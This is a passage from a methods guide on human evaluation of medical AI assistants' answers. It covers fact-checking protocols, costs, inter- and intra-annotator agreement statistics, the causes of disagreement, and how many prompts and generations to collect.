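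| Study | Design | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | As study 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As study 2, new articles about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Separate groups, with a record of search results | +10.7 | +15.0 |

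Searching seems to have made people more willing to believe news in general. In studies 1 and 5, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so people may have become slightly better at telling them apart. In the other three studies, belief in false articles rose more.

*Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues, 2023) seems to point the same way. In this study, 183 students in Italy and Switzerland judged headlines before and after an online search. Correct judgements of false headlines fell from 96% to 80%. But there were only three false headlines, no group judged them twice without searching, and the change in the students' average rating of them wasn't statistically significant. Correct judgements of the three true headlines rose from 19% to 88%.

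### What might explain the conflict

The students' result is partly explained by their starting point. Before searching, they rejected almost every headline, true or false, so they scored 96% on the false ones. That score could fall much further than it could rise. Searching helped them considerably overall, raising their accuracy across true and false headlines from under 60% to about 84%.

Starting accuracy can't explain the results from Aslett and colleagues as easily. In study 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly judged an article to be false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. These are percentages of each group, so the larger number of people who started with the right answer doesn't account for the difference.

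The topic doesn't explain the conflict well either. Searching increased belief in false Covid-19 articles in study 4. After searching, the students did significantly worse on only one false headline, which claimed that coconut oil works against Covid-19. Yet *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people found misleading videos less credible after an internet search, with the average rating for content falling from 2.2 to 1.9.

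The choice of articles may matter more than the broad topic. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, searching raised the correlation between liberal and conservative workers' average ratings from 0.69 to 0.81 on political articles that Facebook had flagged for possible fact-checking. On popular articles collected by a team that included Aslett, the correlation stayed at 0.83. The correlation measures agreement rather than accuracy, but these results suggest that searching may help less with the kind of article that Aslett and colleagues tested.

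The evidence is strongest for the quality of the search results. In study 5, a browser extension recorded what people saw on Google. Searches about false articles returned at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. When at least a tenth of the results came from unreliable sites, people were more likely to believe a false article than those who hadn't searched. When all the results came from very reliable sites, they were neither more nor less likely to believe it. Good results may have prevented the increase in belief, but there is no sign that they helped people reject false articles.

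The results people get depend partly on their search terms. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none that mentioned famine without "engineered" in front of it did. More generally, 77% of searches that copied a false article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Only about 9% of searches copied the headline or address, so by these figures about three quarters of the searches that returned an unreliable site used other wording.

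In *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same searches. People who ended up believing a false article had used more of the headline's words, made fewer searches and seen results from less reliable sites. This doesn't prove that the wording misled them, because someone who already believes an article may be more likely to copy its headline and stop after one search. Elsweiler and colleagues then tested four search tips in an experiment with 200 people, but none significantly improved the quality of the results. The most promising tip was that people who read all the search results had done better. Of those who saw it, 78% recognised a false article, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. With about 40 people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

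### How far this applies to model outputs

Searching for a false news story often leads to other sites that repeat it, sometimes word for word. A language model's error about a medicine may appear nowhere else, so if B invents a maximum dose, an annotator who searches for the real one will probably find a reliable page and no website that agrees with B. Reliable information about an established drug has usually been online for years, while fact-checkers may need days or weeks to respond to a new story. For errors like this, the experiment by Nahar and colleagues is a better guide than the news studies.

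Other errors repeat claims that are already popular online. Models learn from websites, including those that sell herbal remedies as natural and safe. If B repeats a seller's claim about St John's wort, an annotator may find the same claim on several other shops' websites and take that as confirmation. The results from Aslett and colleagues, and their finding about search terms, are more relevant here. An annotator who pastes B's sentence into a search engine is more likely to find its source than one who types "St John's wort contraceptive pill interaction".

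The team could reduce this risk by filling the search box with the patient's question, much as Nahar and colleagues provided a suggested query. The suggested query may be one reason their participants found good results so often, although they didn't test this. The team should also turn off any summary that a language model writes above the results, since it would bring back the machine suggestions the team removed from the annotation screen.

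### Different annotators find different evidence

When annotators search separately, they may disagree because they read different pages. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, consistency between workers (the intraclass correlation) was 0.42 without research, 0.46 when workers searched for themselves and 0.51 when they read shared links. Some of the extra agreement may come from shared mistakes, because a misleading link affects everyone who reads it. The average of several workers' ratings matched the journalists' ratings better when each worker had searched separately.

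That advantage appears only with several ratings per item. A single worker did about equally well with shared links (a correlation of 0.524 with a journalist) and with their own search (0.521). Matching one journalist took 3.8 workers with shared links, compared with 3.4 who had searched for themselves. If the medicines team can assign only two annotators to each output, it loses little accuracy by showing both the same evidence.

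The pages people open can also be less reliable than the search results as a whole. Elsweiler and colleagues used a service that scores news sites for reliability from 0 to 100. Among people who saw no search tip, the scored results averaged 90, while the scored results they clicked on averaged 86. About a third of the pages they clicked on had no score because the service hadn't checked them, so those pages weren't necessarily unreliable.

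Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, limited this variation by choosing the possible sources before the annotators started work. They split 170 model answers to 85 questions about rumours on Japanese social media into 1,913 claims. For each claim, a search tool found up to ten pages from a list of approved websites, including those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations. Three professional annotators separately judged every claim as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from these pages, and recorded the address and passage they relied on.

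The annotators relied on only 667 of the 10,011 pages available to them. Within the largest group of approved sites, government pages made up 30% of the pages available but 38% of those chosen, while company pages made up 35% of those available and 32% of those chosen. Japan's health ministry was the most common source. But the annotators read pages in the order given and stopped once they could decide, so a different order might have led them to choose different pages.

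To check the labels, two more annotators judged 50 of the claims again, using the passage from the original judgement. All three labels matched on 94% of the claims. This tests whether people interpret the same passage in the same way, but not whether they would find that passage, or an equally good one, if they searched again.

Finding evidence may require more skill than reading it. When Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the deciding passage, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models had to find the passage among the candidate pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. This may not hold for people, but if it does, two annotators who agree about a saved passage could still reach different verdicts when each has to search.

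Careful annotators may also disagree because they searched at different times. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change, so they attached a date to every label. When Elsweiler and colleagues returned to the 17 false articles from study 5 about two years later, nine had disappeared from the web and the researchers had to use archived copies. New searches about the articles also returned more reliable sites than the original searches had. The new searches used a different search engine and queries written by a language model, but Elsweiler and colleagues suspect that the removal of false articles and changes in search rankings explain much of the improvement.

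### What it costs to check every claim

Research takes time, but it can reduce the number of ratings a team needs. Resnick and colleagues paid 50 cents per rating without research and $1 with it. Eight workers who did no research therefore cost $4, the same as four who did, and either group roughly matched one journalist. (The paper's discussion gives eleven workers and $5.50 for the group without research, which doesn't fit its estimate of 7.69 workers.) Research was clearly the better buy for results better than one journalist's, because no affordable number of ratings without it was enough.

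Checking each claim separately costs much more. Niwa and colleagues paid about $2.50 per judgement, or $7.50 for the three judgements of each claim. A judgement took three minutes on average, and each model answer contained about 11 claims.

If the medicines team collected one output from each assistant for 40 prompts, it would have 80 outputs and about 900 claims. At prices for general annotators rather than pharmacists, three judgements per claim would cost roughly $6,800 of the team's $7,000 budget, and one judgement per claim would cost about $2,300.

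The team could save money by checking only some of the claims. It would be safer to choose them by how much harm they could do if wrong than by whether they directly answer the patient's question. Direct answers made up a quarter of the claims that Niwa and colleagues collected, so checking only those would bring the total cost of three judgements per claim down to about $1,700. But in the warfarin example, this would miss the dangerous suggestion to take naproxen, because the direct answer was the advice not to take ibuprofen and the naproxen suggestion was an extra.

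### A protocol for the medicines team

A fixed packet with a restricted search tool as a backup would suit this team. Resnick and colleagues also suspect that combining shared links with individual searching would work best, although they didn't test this.

1. **Prepare one packet per prompt.** For the St John's wort question, it could contain a health service's page on the herb and the section on interactions from the pill's leaflet. Both assistants' outputs then face the same evidence.
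2. **Limit the search tool to approved sites.** These could include the health service, the medicines regulator and a professional drug reference. Annotators use the tool only for claims that the packet doesn't settle. The team should try out the list first, as Niwa and colleagues did. They added two groups of websites after a pilot showed that annotators needed more sources.
3. **Set a time limit.** Ten minutes per output would come to about 13 hours for 80 outputs, or $800 for a pharmacist who charges $60 an hour. Annotators should start with the claims that could hurt someone, and note when they run out of time. If B writes longer answers than A, the limit leaves less time for each of B's claims, so more of its errors may escape.
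4. **Save the evidence.** For every claim that affects the rating, the annotator records the page's address, the relevant passage, the date and any search terms. An address alone isn't enough, because the page may change or disappear.
5. **Offer "unable to determine" as an answer, and ask why.** The annotator may have found nothing relevant, found sources that disagree, or run out of time.
6. **Have a second annotator rate the output from the saved evidence.** This person shouldn't see the first rating or do any more searching.

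The reasons in the fifth step matter because annotators can choose the same option for different problems. In a small evaluation in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), six annotators judged whether sentences from model outputs were factual and could search the web if they were unsure. They were supposed to choose "unable to decide" when a sentence made no claim, and they chose it in 25 of 120 judgements. The researchers left these out of the score but acknowledged that annotators might have had various reasons for the choice. Some of the 25 may have been about factual claims that an annotator tried and failed to check.

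This answer is also likely to be common. Niwa and colleagues' annotators couldn't settle 29% of the claims, although all but two claims had at least one page to consult. The medicines team shouldn't count such answers as a 3 or drop them from the average. If B's outputs contain vague promises that no source can confirm or refute, dropping those outputs would make B look better than it is. The team should send these outputs to a pharmacist and report how many there were for each assistant.

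If the two annotators disagree about the same saved evidence, probably one of them has misread a passage or the two interpret the rating scale differently. Even when they agree, the first annotator may have relied on a poor page or missed a better one. To find out how often this happens, the team could ask someone to research perhaps ten of the outputs again without the packet or the saved passages.

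## Measuring and improving annotator consistency

Two pharmacists may read the same saved evidence and still rate an answer 5 and 2. The medicines team needs to know how often this happens, whether each pharmacist would give the same rating again, and what caused the difference. Inter-annotator agreement is how closely different people's ratings of the same output match. Intra-annotator consistency is how closely one person's ratings match when they rate the same output again later. High scores on both don't prove that the ratings are right, as the lay annotators who preferred B's warfarin answer showed. Low scores are a reason to look for a fault in the study before trusting its result.

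### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two annotators gave the same rating. It can be high by chance. If two annotators each mark a random 96% of outputs as correct without reading any of them, they will agree on about 92%.

Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each rating. Suppose two annotators mark 100 outputs as correct or wrong, in two different studies:

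| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say correct | 46 | 92 |
| Both say wrong | 46 | 0 |
| Only the first annotator says wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second annotator says wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 92.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | -0.04 |

Observed agreement is 0.92 in both studies. In study 1, each annotator says "correct" half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "correct" plus 0.5 × 0.5 for "wrong", or 0.5, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.84. In study 2, each says "correct" 96% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.96 × 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.9232, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.9232) ÷ 0.0768, or about -0.04.

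*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, calls this the kappa paradox and lists alternatives that estimate chance agreement differently. Bennett's S assumes that annotators who guess would use every rating equally often, and is 0.84 for both studies. Gwet's AC1, which is designed to be more stable when one rating dominates, is 0.84 for study 1 and 0.91 for study 2. A researcher could therefore describe agreement in study 2 as worse than chance or as excellent, depending on the statistic.

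The low kappa is the more useful figure for the medicines team because the team wants to find wrong answers, and in study 2 each annotator found four but they agreed on none of them. But that kappa is very unstable. If both annotators had marked two of the eight disputed outputs as wrong, raw agreement would have risen only to 94%, but kappa would have jumped to 0.37. The team should report the counts and a confidence interval with any kappa. It should also measure agreement on a sample with plenty of wrong answers, because a sample with hardly any can't show whether annotators recognise them.

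In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model split other models' responses into separate claims and judged whether each was true. Three people then checked its verdicts on 100 responses. They accepted 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts, and the first two agreed with each other on 99.8% of claims. Yet after correction for chance, the third person's agreement with the other two was close to zero.

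This doesn't mean the third person was guessing, because the first two rejected so few verdicts that kappa between either of them and the third couldn't have exceeded about 0.07, even if the third had also rejected every verdict they rejected. The third person might have been too strict or the only one to read carefully. Wu and colleagues sensibly call the exercise a limited check, although elsewhere in the paper they describe the verdicts as well aligned with human annotations. The annotators also saw each verdict before judging it, so anchoring may have raised their agreement.

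### Scales and larger groups of annotators

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa gives a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same weight as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more. With linear weights, the gap between 1 and 5 counts four times as much as the gap between 4 and 5, and with quadratic weights it counts 16 times as much.

The choice of how to weight disagreements makes a large difference to kappa. For annotators who shared a reference translation, Fomicheva and Specia reported a kappa of 0.197, which rose to 0.373 with linear weights and to 0.662 in a version that ignored one-point differences. The annotators often disagreed by a single point, and ordinary kappa overstates how much that matters. But 0.662 is generous, because even careless annotators will often be within a point of each other on a five-point scale.

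Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa compare only two people, who must both rate every output. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, including when each of them rates only some of the outputs:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how alpha counts disagreement. For labels such as "correct" and "wrong", any mismatch counts as full disagreement. For ratings from 1 to 5, the ordinal version counts larger gaps more heavily. The medicines team should use ordinal alpha if it has more than two annotators or divides the outputs among them.

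Correlation is a poor substitute for a measure of agreement because it misses consistent differences in strictness. If one pharmacist gives three outputs 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, their ratings correlate perfectly although they never give the same output the same score. If one rates mostly assistant A's outputs and the other mostly assistant B's, their difference in strictness will look like a difference between the assistants.

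Some researchers label ranges of kappa and alpha values as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement. James notes that these cut-offs aren't universally accepted and work poorly for complex or subjective tasks. Reporting how often two annotators' scores differed by two points or more is more informative, as is reading the outputs where they differed that much.

### Would the same person give the same rating again?

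Researchers rarely check whether an annotator judges the same item the same way twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this intra-annotator agreement, over half of them on machine translation.

They also ran their own test, in which crowd workers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks. Of the 30 workers who started, 16 came back two weeks later to label the same items again.

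| Task | Two people gave the same label | One person gave the same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Annotators contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary items. But annotators contradicted themselves almost as often as they disagreed with one another, which suggests that much of the disagreement didn't come from lasting differences between them.

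A team can measure an annotator's consistency using hidden repeats, which are outputs that the annotator rates a second time without warning. *LLMEval* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example for language models. It evaluated 20 models, and about 2% of the tasks were repeats. On-site annotators were the most consistent and members of the public were the least, with consistency scores as low as 0.3. The two groups also used different response formats, which may explain part of the gap.

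Their scoring method was also lenient. If someone rated the same task four times and answered 1, 1, 1 and 0, this counted as 75% consistent because three of the four answers matched. But four answers make six pairs, and only three of those match, so pairwise agreement was only 50%. A team that repeats each output once avoids this problem, since the two ratings either match or they don't.

### When to repeat an output, and how often

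If an item comes up again too soon, the annotator may remember the first rating and copy it. In most of the papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, annotators rated the repeated items within the same session. They cite two earlier studies, one that compared gaps from minutes to days and another that compared gaps from one week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the gap grew. Fading memory could explain this, but so could a change in how people applied the scale.

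The medicines team should leave at least several days between the two ratings, and two weeks if its schedule allows. It should avoid repeating outputs that are easy to remember, such as one that gives absurd advice. If annotators rate outputs in pairs, the team can also swap the order of the two outputs for the second rating. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this after a substantial delay, with annotators rating how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Annotators repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their two ratings never differed by more than one point.

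Those results are encouraging, but 24 repeats leave a lot of uncertainty. An exact match in 16 of 24 cases is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 82%. The uncertainty is greater for a single annotator with fewer repeats:

| Repeats | Exact matches | Approximate 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 | 32 | 65% to 90% |

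A fixed percentage is a bad way to choose the number of repeats. In the *LLMEval* study, 2% came to thousands of repeats overall but an average of only about two per person. In a study of 80 outputs, 2% would be fewer than two repeats. If two pharmacists each rated all 80 outputs, ten repeats apiece would cost about $200 in total, at ten minutes per output and $60 an hour. Ten repeats each would be enough to reveal a serious problem, but too few to show which pharmacist is more consistent.

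When the team repeats an item, it should show the annotator the evidence saved the first time, but not the earlier rating or notes, so that a change in rating can't come from looking at a different web page.

Measuring consistency on easy repeats can overstate it. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one person labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents full of stock phrases. When the same phrase recurred weeks or months later, the annotator's labels matched at least 99% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper bound because exact repeats are the easiest to label consistently. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) found lower consistency, an alpha of about 0.80, when a person sorted news articles by topic a second time without seeing the earlier labels. GPT-4o reached 0.93 on the same test, but a model can also score high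 by repeating the same mistakes.

For preferences, researchers can check consistency without asking annotators to repeat judgments. Someone who prefers output 1 to output 2, output 2 to output 3, and output 3 to output 1 has contradicted themselves. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a measure based on this, partly because repeating judgments takes time and money and partly because tiredness and distraction can affect the repeats. The measure doesn't work for ratings from 1 to 5, and it needs at least three outputs per prompt, so it wouldn't help a team with one output from each of two assistants.

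### Why annotators disagree

Suppose a patient asks whether they can have a glass of wine while taking the antibiotic metronidazole. Assistant A answers that one glass is unlikely to cause a problem. One annotator gives this answer a 5 and another gives it a 2. There are at least four possible reasons for the disagreement, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | What happened here | Remedy |
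|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One annotator skimmed the answer | Attention checks, shorter sessions, hourly pay, replacing the annotator |
| Unclear instructions | They disagree about whether a missing warning makes an answer less correct | A clearer definition, with examples |
| Missing knowledge | One doesn't know the drug and guessed | Sources to consult, or an annotator with the right training |
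| A real difference of view | Both know that official guidance conflicts, and they weigh it differently | Keep both ratings and report the split |

The wrong remedy can do harm. If the team rewrites the instructions so that both pharmacists must give a 2, their agreement will improve, but the results will no longer show that experts disagree. If the team treats an annotator's guess as a difference of view, it will leave an error in the data.

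Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate some of these causes using the agreement figures alone. They reasoned that when annotators disagree with each other but repeat their own ratings, the disagreement probably reflects real differences of view, and that when annotators don't repeat their own ratings either, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. To test this, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two researchers often disagreed about the labels, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and the labels they settled on didn't explain the agreement figures.

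Unclear instructions can also produce stable disagreement. If one pharmacist always marks down answers for missing warnings and the other never does, each will be consistent over time. An annotator with a false belief about a drug will be consistent too.

Asking annotators for reasons is more informative. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how one sentence related to another and explained each label. They then judged whether each label-explanation pair was valid, making 7,732 judgements of 1,933 explanations for 500 items. A label is probably a mistake if annotators reject its explanation, while two different labels with valid explanations point to a real difference. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2026) found cases in which people chose different labels but gave similar explanations. Similarly, two pharmacists rating answers for the medicines team might both write "doesn't mention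 the official warning" but give scores of 4 and 2. They agree about the answer, so the team needs to fix its scale.

Explaining every score in a sentence takes time, so the team could ask annotators to do this only in the pilot. After that, it could ask both annotators to explain their scores for an output only when those scores differ by two points or more.

### When majority vote discards information

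Majority vote works well when a question has one right answer and annotators make occasional, unrelated mistakes, because two careful annotators then outvote the one who misread the question.

Majority voting can also hide a difference between two assistants, A and B. Suppose three pharmacists mark each output as safe or unsafe. All three mark every output from B as safe, but only two of the three mark each output from A as safe. By majority vote, both assistants are 100% safe. Counting all the votes gives B 100% and A 67%, and the reasons for the objections to A would matter to a patient.

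An annotator who disagrees with the majority may be the only one who noticed an error. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a majority vote would have removed nearly every objection from the third annotator, and the paper gives no reason to think those objections were wrong. The medicines team should keep every individual rating and have another pharmacist read any output that even one annotator considers dangerous.

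### Rating sentences instead of whole answers

Breaking a summary into atomic content units raised agreement in the study by Liu and colleagues. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of this idea on medical answers. It used 100 questions from real patients, each answered once by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians worked in two groups of three, and each group rated the answers to 50 questions. They rated whole answers in some batches and up to six individual sentences per answer in others.

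The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which, like Bennett's S, assumes that annotators who guess would choose each rating equally often. They calculated kappa in two ways for sentence ratings. One compared annotators' ratings of each sentence, and the other combined each annotator's sentence ratings into a verdict on the whole answer before comparing the verdicts.

| Quality | Whole answers | Sentences, two versions |
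|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Bologna and colleagues recommend rating sentences for correctness and whole answers for relevance. The reasoning is plausible, since a physician can often check a sentence about a dose on its own but needs the whole answer to judge whether it addressed the patient's question.

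However, the agreement figures for correctness are less impressive than they look, because almost every answer passed. With sentence ratings, correctness scores averaged 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians. If these are roughly the shares of answers without a marked error, about 97% passed, and chance would produce about 94% agreement. A Randolph's kappa of 0.88 on a yes-or-no verdict also corresponds to 94% raw agreement. As in study 2 above, the physicians may have agreed that most answers were fine without agreeing on which ones contained errors.

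The change in method also affected the ranking. The physicians' answers scored lowest for correctness (0.78) when annotators rated whole answers, and highest when they rated sentences. Bologna and colleagues suggest that whole-answer ratings favoured the models' longer answers. Annotators may also have marked down short answers for what they left out, which they couldn't do when rating a single sentence. For the medicines team, a missing warning can be as serious as a false statement, so sentence ratings would need a separate question about omissions.

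Each physician also rated six of the answers again at the end. Their correctness ratings matched their earlier ones 97.2% of the time when they rated whole answers and 86.4% when they rated sentences, whereas agreement between physicians was higher for sentences. The researchers acknowledge that six answers are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that a design that improves one kind of consistency may not improve the other.

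Sentence ratings took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239. Rating only three sentences brought the time down to about the lower figure, and the results correlated at more than 0.8 with those from six. That may be good enough for an average score. But if one sentence in a six-sentence answer recommends naproxen to someone on warfarin, a random sample of three will miss it half the time. The medicines team should have annotators read the whole answer, mark any sentence that contains an error, and then give the overall rating.

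### Comparing pairs and removing unreliable annotators

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, collected 47,320 pairwise judgements from 420 crowd workers. The workers compared answers that people or GPT-4o had written from search results, on seven qualities such as coverage and consistency of style. Five workers judged each pair.

Average agreement was low at first, with an alpha of 0.19. The researchers then used MACE, a statistical method, to estimate each worker's competence, and removed roughly the lowest quarter of workers. Alpha rose to 0.41. When they also removed about a fifth of the pairs as too similar to tell apart, it reached 0.48.

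Some of that improvement was bound to happen. MACE has no answer key, so it estimates competence largely from how well a worker's choices fit everyone else's. Removing people who disagree with the rest will raise agreement even if some of them were right. The researchers also classed pairs as "too similar" when workers failed to reach a majority on most qualities, and leaving out disputed pairs raises agreement almost by definition. Three of the researchers judged 30 of those pairs themselves and agreed hardly better than chance (an alpha of 0.03), which gives some independent support for leaving them out.

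When workers in a smaller test rated one answer at a time, alpha was 0.21 after the same correction for competence, compared with 0.41 for pairs. This suggests that people agree more easily on which of two answers is better than on how good a single answer is. But the study left out factual correctness, so it gives the medicines team little reason to abandon its scale.

The team also shouldn't remove annotators just because they disagree with the others. A lone pharmacist among lay annotators could look like the least competent. Testing annotators on outputs with known errors is fairer.

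### Confusing screens and tired annotators

A poorly designed interface can cause disagreement even when the instructions are good. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched people use the four response formats that Popp and colleagues compared. Many annotators never found the definitions of the qualities they were rating, which appeared only when they hovered over a small icon. Clicking the icon sent them back to the top of the page. Annotators who rated single outputs also had to scroll up and down to reread the text before each question.

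The researchers redesigned one format with an introductory page, definitions that opened with a click, and texts that stayed in view. They tested it on five new annotators, two of whom still had trouble finding the definitions. The five used the middle rating 33 times, compared with 59 times for the five who had used the old version, but the redesign also changed the labels on the scale, which alone could explain the drop. Consistency between annotators barely changed, with the intraclass correlation rising from 0.965 to 0.975. The paper gives both figures the same confidence interval, -0.18 to 0.26, which is impossible because it contains neither of them. The study is more useful as a list of faults to look for than as proof that fixing them improves ratings.

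Evidence on fatigue is mixed. Fomicheva and Specia's annotators rated 100 translations in around an hour. Agreement was highest between the 20th and 40th translations, and towards the end each person's ratings varied less, perhaps because they had started giving everything a similar score. However, agreement was low throughout, and the calculation used the resampling method in which Ma and colleagues later found mistakes. If everyone saw the translations in the same order, differences between the translations could also explain the pattern.

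Gienapp and colleagues found no such decline. Their workers compared 15 pairs in about 25 minutes, and alpha was 0.19 for the first half and 0.20 for the second. Sessions of half an hour may be too short to tire people. Fomicheva and Specia recommend training annotators first and splitting the work into smaller batches, which takes the medicines team almost no extra effort.

### From the pilot to the final ratings

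The medicines team should begin with a pilot of perhaps 20 outputs, choosing them so that a pharmacist believes at least half contain errors. Two annotators rate each output separately and write a sentence explaining each rating. At ten minutes per output, this costs about $400. The team calculates agreement from these first ratings, because ratings that annotators change after talking to each other are no longer independent.

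The annotators then discuss every output on which they differed by two points or more, to find out why they disagreed rather than to reach a compromise. In their two pilots, Bologna and colleagues similarly asked candidates to explain large disagreements before choosing whom to hire. If both annotators noticed that A left out the warning about alcohol but scored the omission differently, the instructions need a rule, such as "An answer that omits a warning about serious harm can't score above 2." If they interpret conflicting guidance differently, the team records this and leaves the instructions unchanged.

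The revised instructions need to be tested on new outputs, because annotators will remember what they decided about the old ones. If agreement improves only on outputs the group has already discussed, the instructions haven't improved.

Each new annotator then takes a qualification test of about ten outputs, including several with known dangerous errors. The pass mark should depend on catching those errors, because someone who gives everything a 4 in a test of mostly good answers will be close to the right rating on average but miss every error. A good record on a crowdsourcing platform isn't enough. Gienapp and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate above 99%, and Abercrombie and colleagues required 100%, but both found low agreement. James reports that feedback and worked examples make new annotators more consistent, so those who narrowly fail could see their mistakes and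 try again with different outputs.

During the main study, the team mixes A's and B's outputs in random order and adds the hidden repeats. The team should check both the number and direction of any changes in the repeated ratings. If a pharmacist changes six of ten ratings, three up and three down, the ratings are noisy. If all six go down, the pharmacist has probably become stricter, which researchers call drift. If the team had scheduled all of A's outputs for the first week and all of B's for the third, a downward drift of 0.3 points would have lowered B's scores relative to A's even if their outputs were equally good.

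If the repeats show drift, the annotator should reread the instructions and examples. Ratings made before and after the rereading may follow different standards, so the team should compare A and B within each period or pay the annotator to rate the affected outputs again.

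## How many prompts and how many generations per prompt

Even careful, consistent annotators can pick the wrong winner if they see too few prompts, or only one unrepresentative output for each. Suppose a patient asks, "How much paracetamol can I take in a day?" In four outputs out of five, assistant A gives the right limit, warns that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and scores 5. In the fifth, it gives a dangerously high limit and scores 1. Assistant B always gives the right limit but never mentions cold remedies, and always scores 4.

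Over many outputs, A averages 4.2 and leads B by 0.2. But a team that collects one output from each assistant will see A ahead by one point four times out of five, and B ahead by three points the fifth time. With only one output, the team can't tell an assistant's typical quality from chance. A practitioner interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

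Luck can also affect the average over a whole set of prompts. In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, experts rated three generations of answers about a high-risk HPV infection. ChatGPT-5.5 Instant averaged 21.39, 21.79 and 21.57, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 21.61, 19.39 and 21.11. DeepSeek would have led by 0.22 points if only the first generation had been rated, and ChatGPT by 2.40 if only the second had been. Some of this variation may have come from the experts, whose individual ratings agreed poorly, with intraclass correlations between 0.13 and 0.22.

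High agreement between annotators doesn't measure how much a model's answers vary from one generation to the next. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* (2026), clinicians agreed closely (about 0.88) on 305 chatbot answers, but the researchers submitted each prompt only once. They rightly call the result a snapshot, since the chatbots might have answered differently the next time.

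The team should start a new conversation for each output so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. *User Beware* (2026), which asked models about drug doses for people with kidney disease, repeated its prompts three times and used a new browser session for each repetition.

### Three sources of noise

The team sends the same prompts to both assistants and analyses the difference, A's rating minus B's. A hard prompt tends to lower both ratings, so much of its effect cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends this paired comparison because it reduces noise without requiring more data.

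Three things still make the difference vary. The table describes each using variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

| Variance | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt variance, Vp | The assistants' typical difference, from one prompt to another | More prompts |
| Seed variance, Vs | The difference between one output from A and one from B, when both answer the same prompt again | More prompts or more seeds |
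| Rating variance, Ve | The rated difference, when someone rates the same two outputs again | More prompts, seeds or ratings |

For example, A may be much better than B on questions about pregnancy and slightly worse on questions about doses, which adds to the prompt variance. The seed variance includes the random variation in both assistants' answers.

With n prompts, m seeds per prompt from each assistant, and k ratings of each output pair:

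variance of the mean difference = Vp/n + Vs/(nm) + Ve/(nmk)

The standard error is the square root of this, the typical distance between the study's estimate and the value that endless repetition would give. Adding prompts reduces all three terms, while adding seeds reduces only the last two. If Vp is 0.2 and the team has 40 prompts, the first term is 0.005, so the standard error can't fall below 0.071 however many outputs the team collects for each prompt.

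The formula assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of what patients ask. If all 40 were about warfarin, the standard error would apply only to questions about warfarin. It also assumes that errors in different ratings are independent, which depends on how the team divides the work among annotators.

### Why six outputs aren't six prompts

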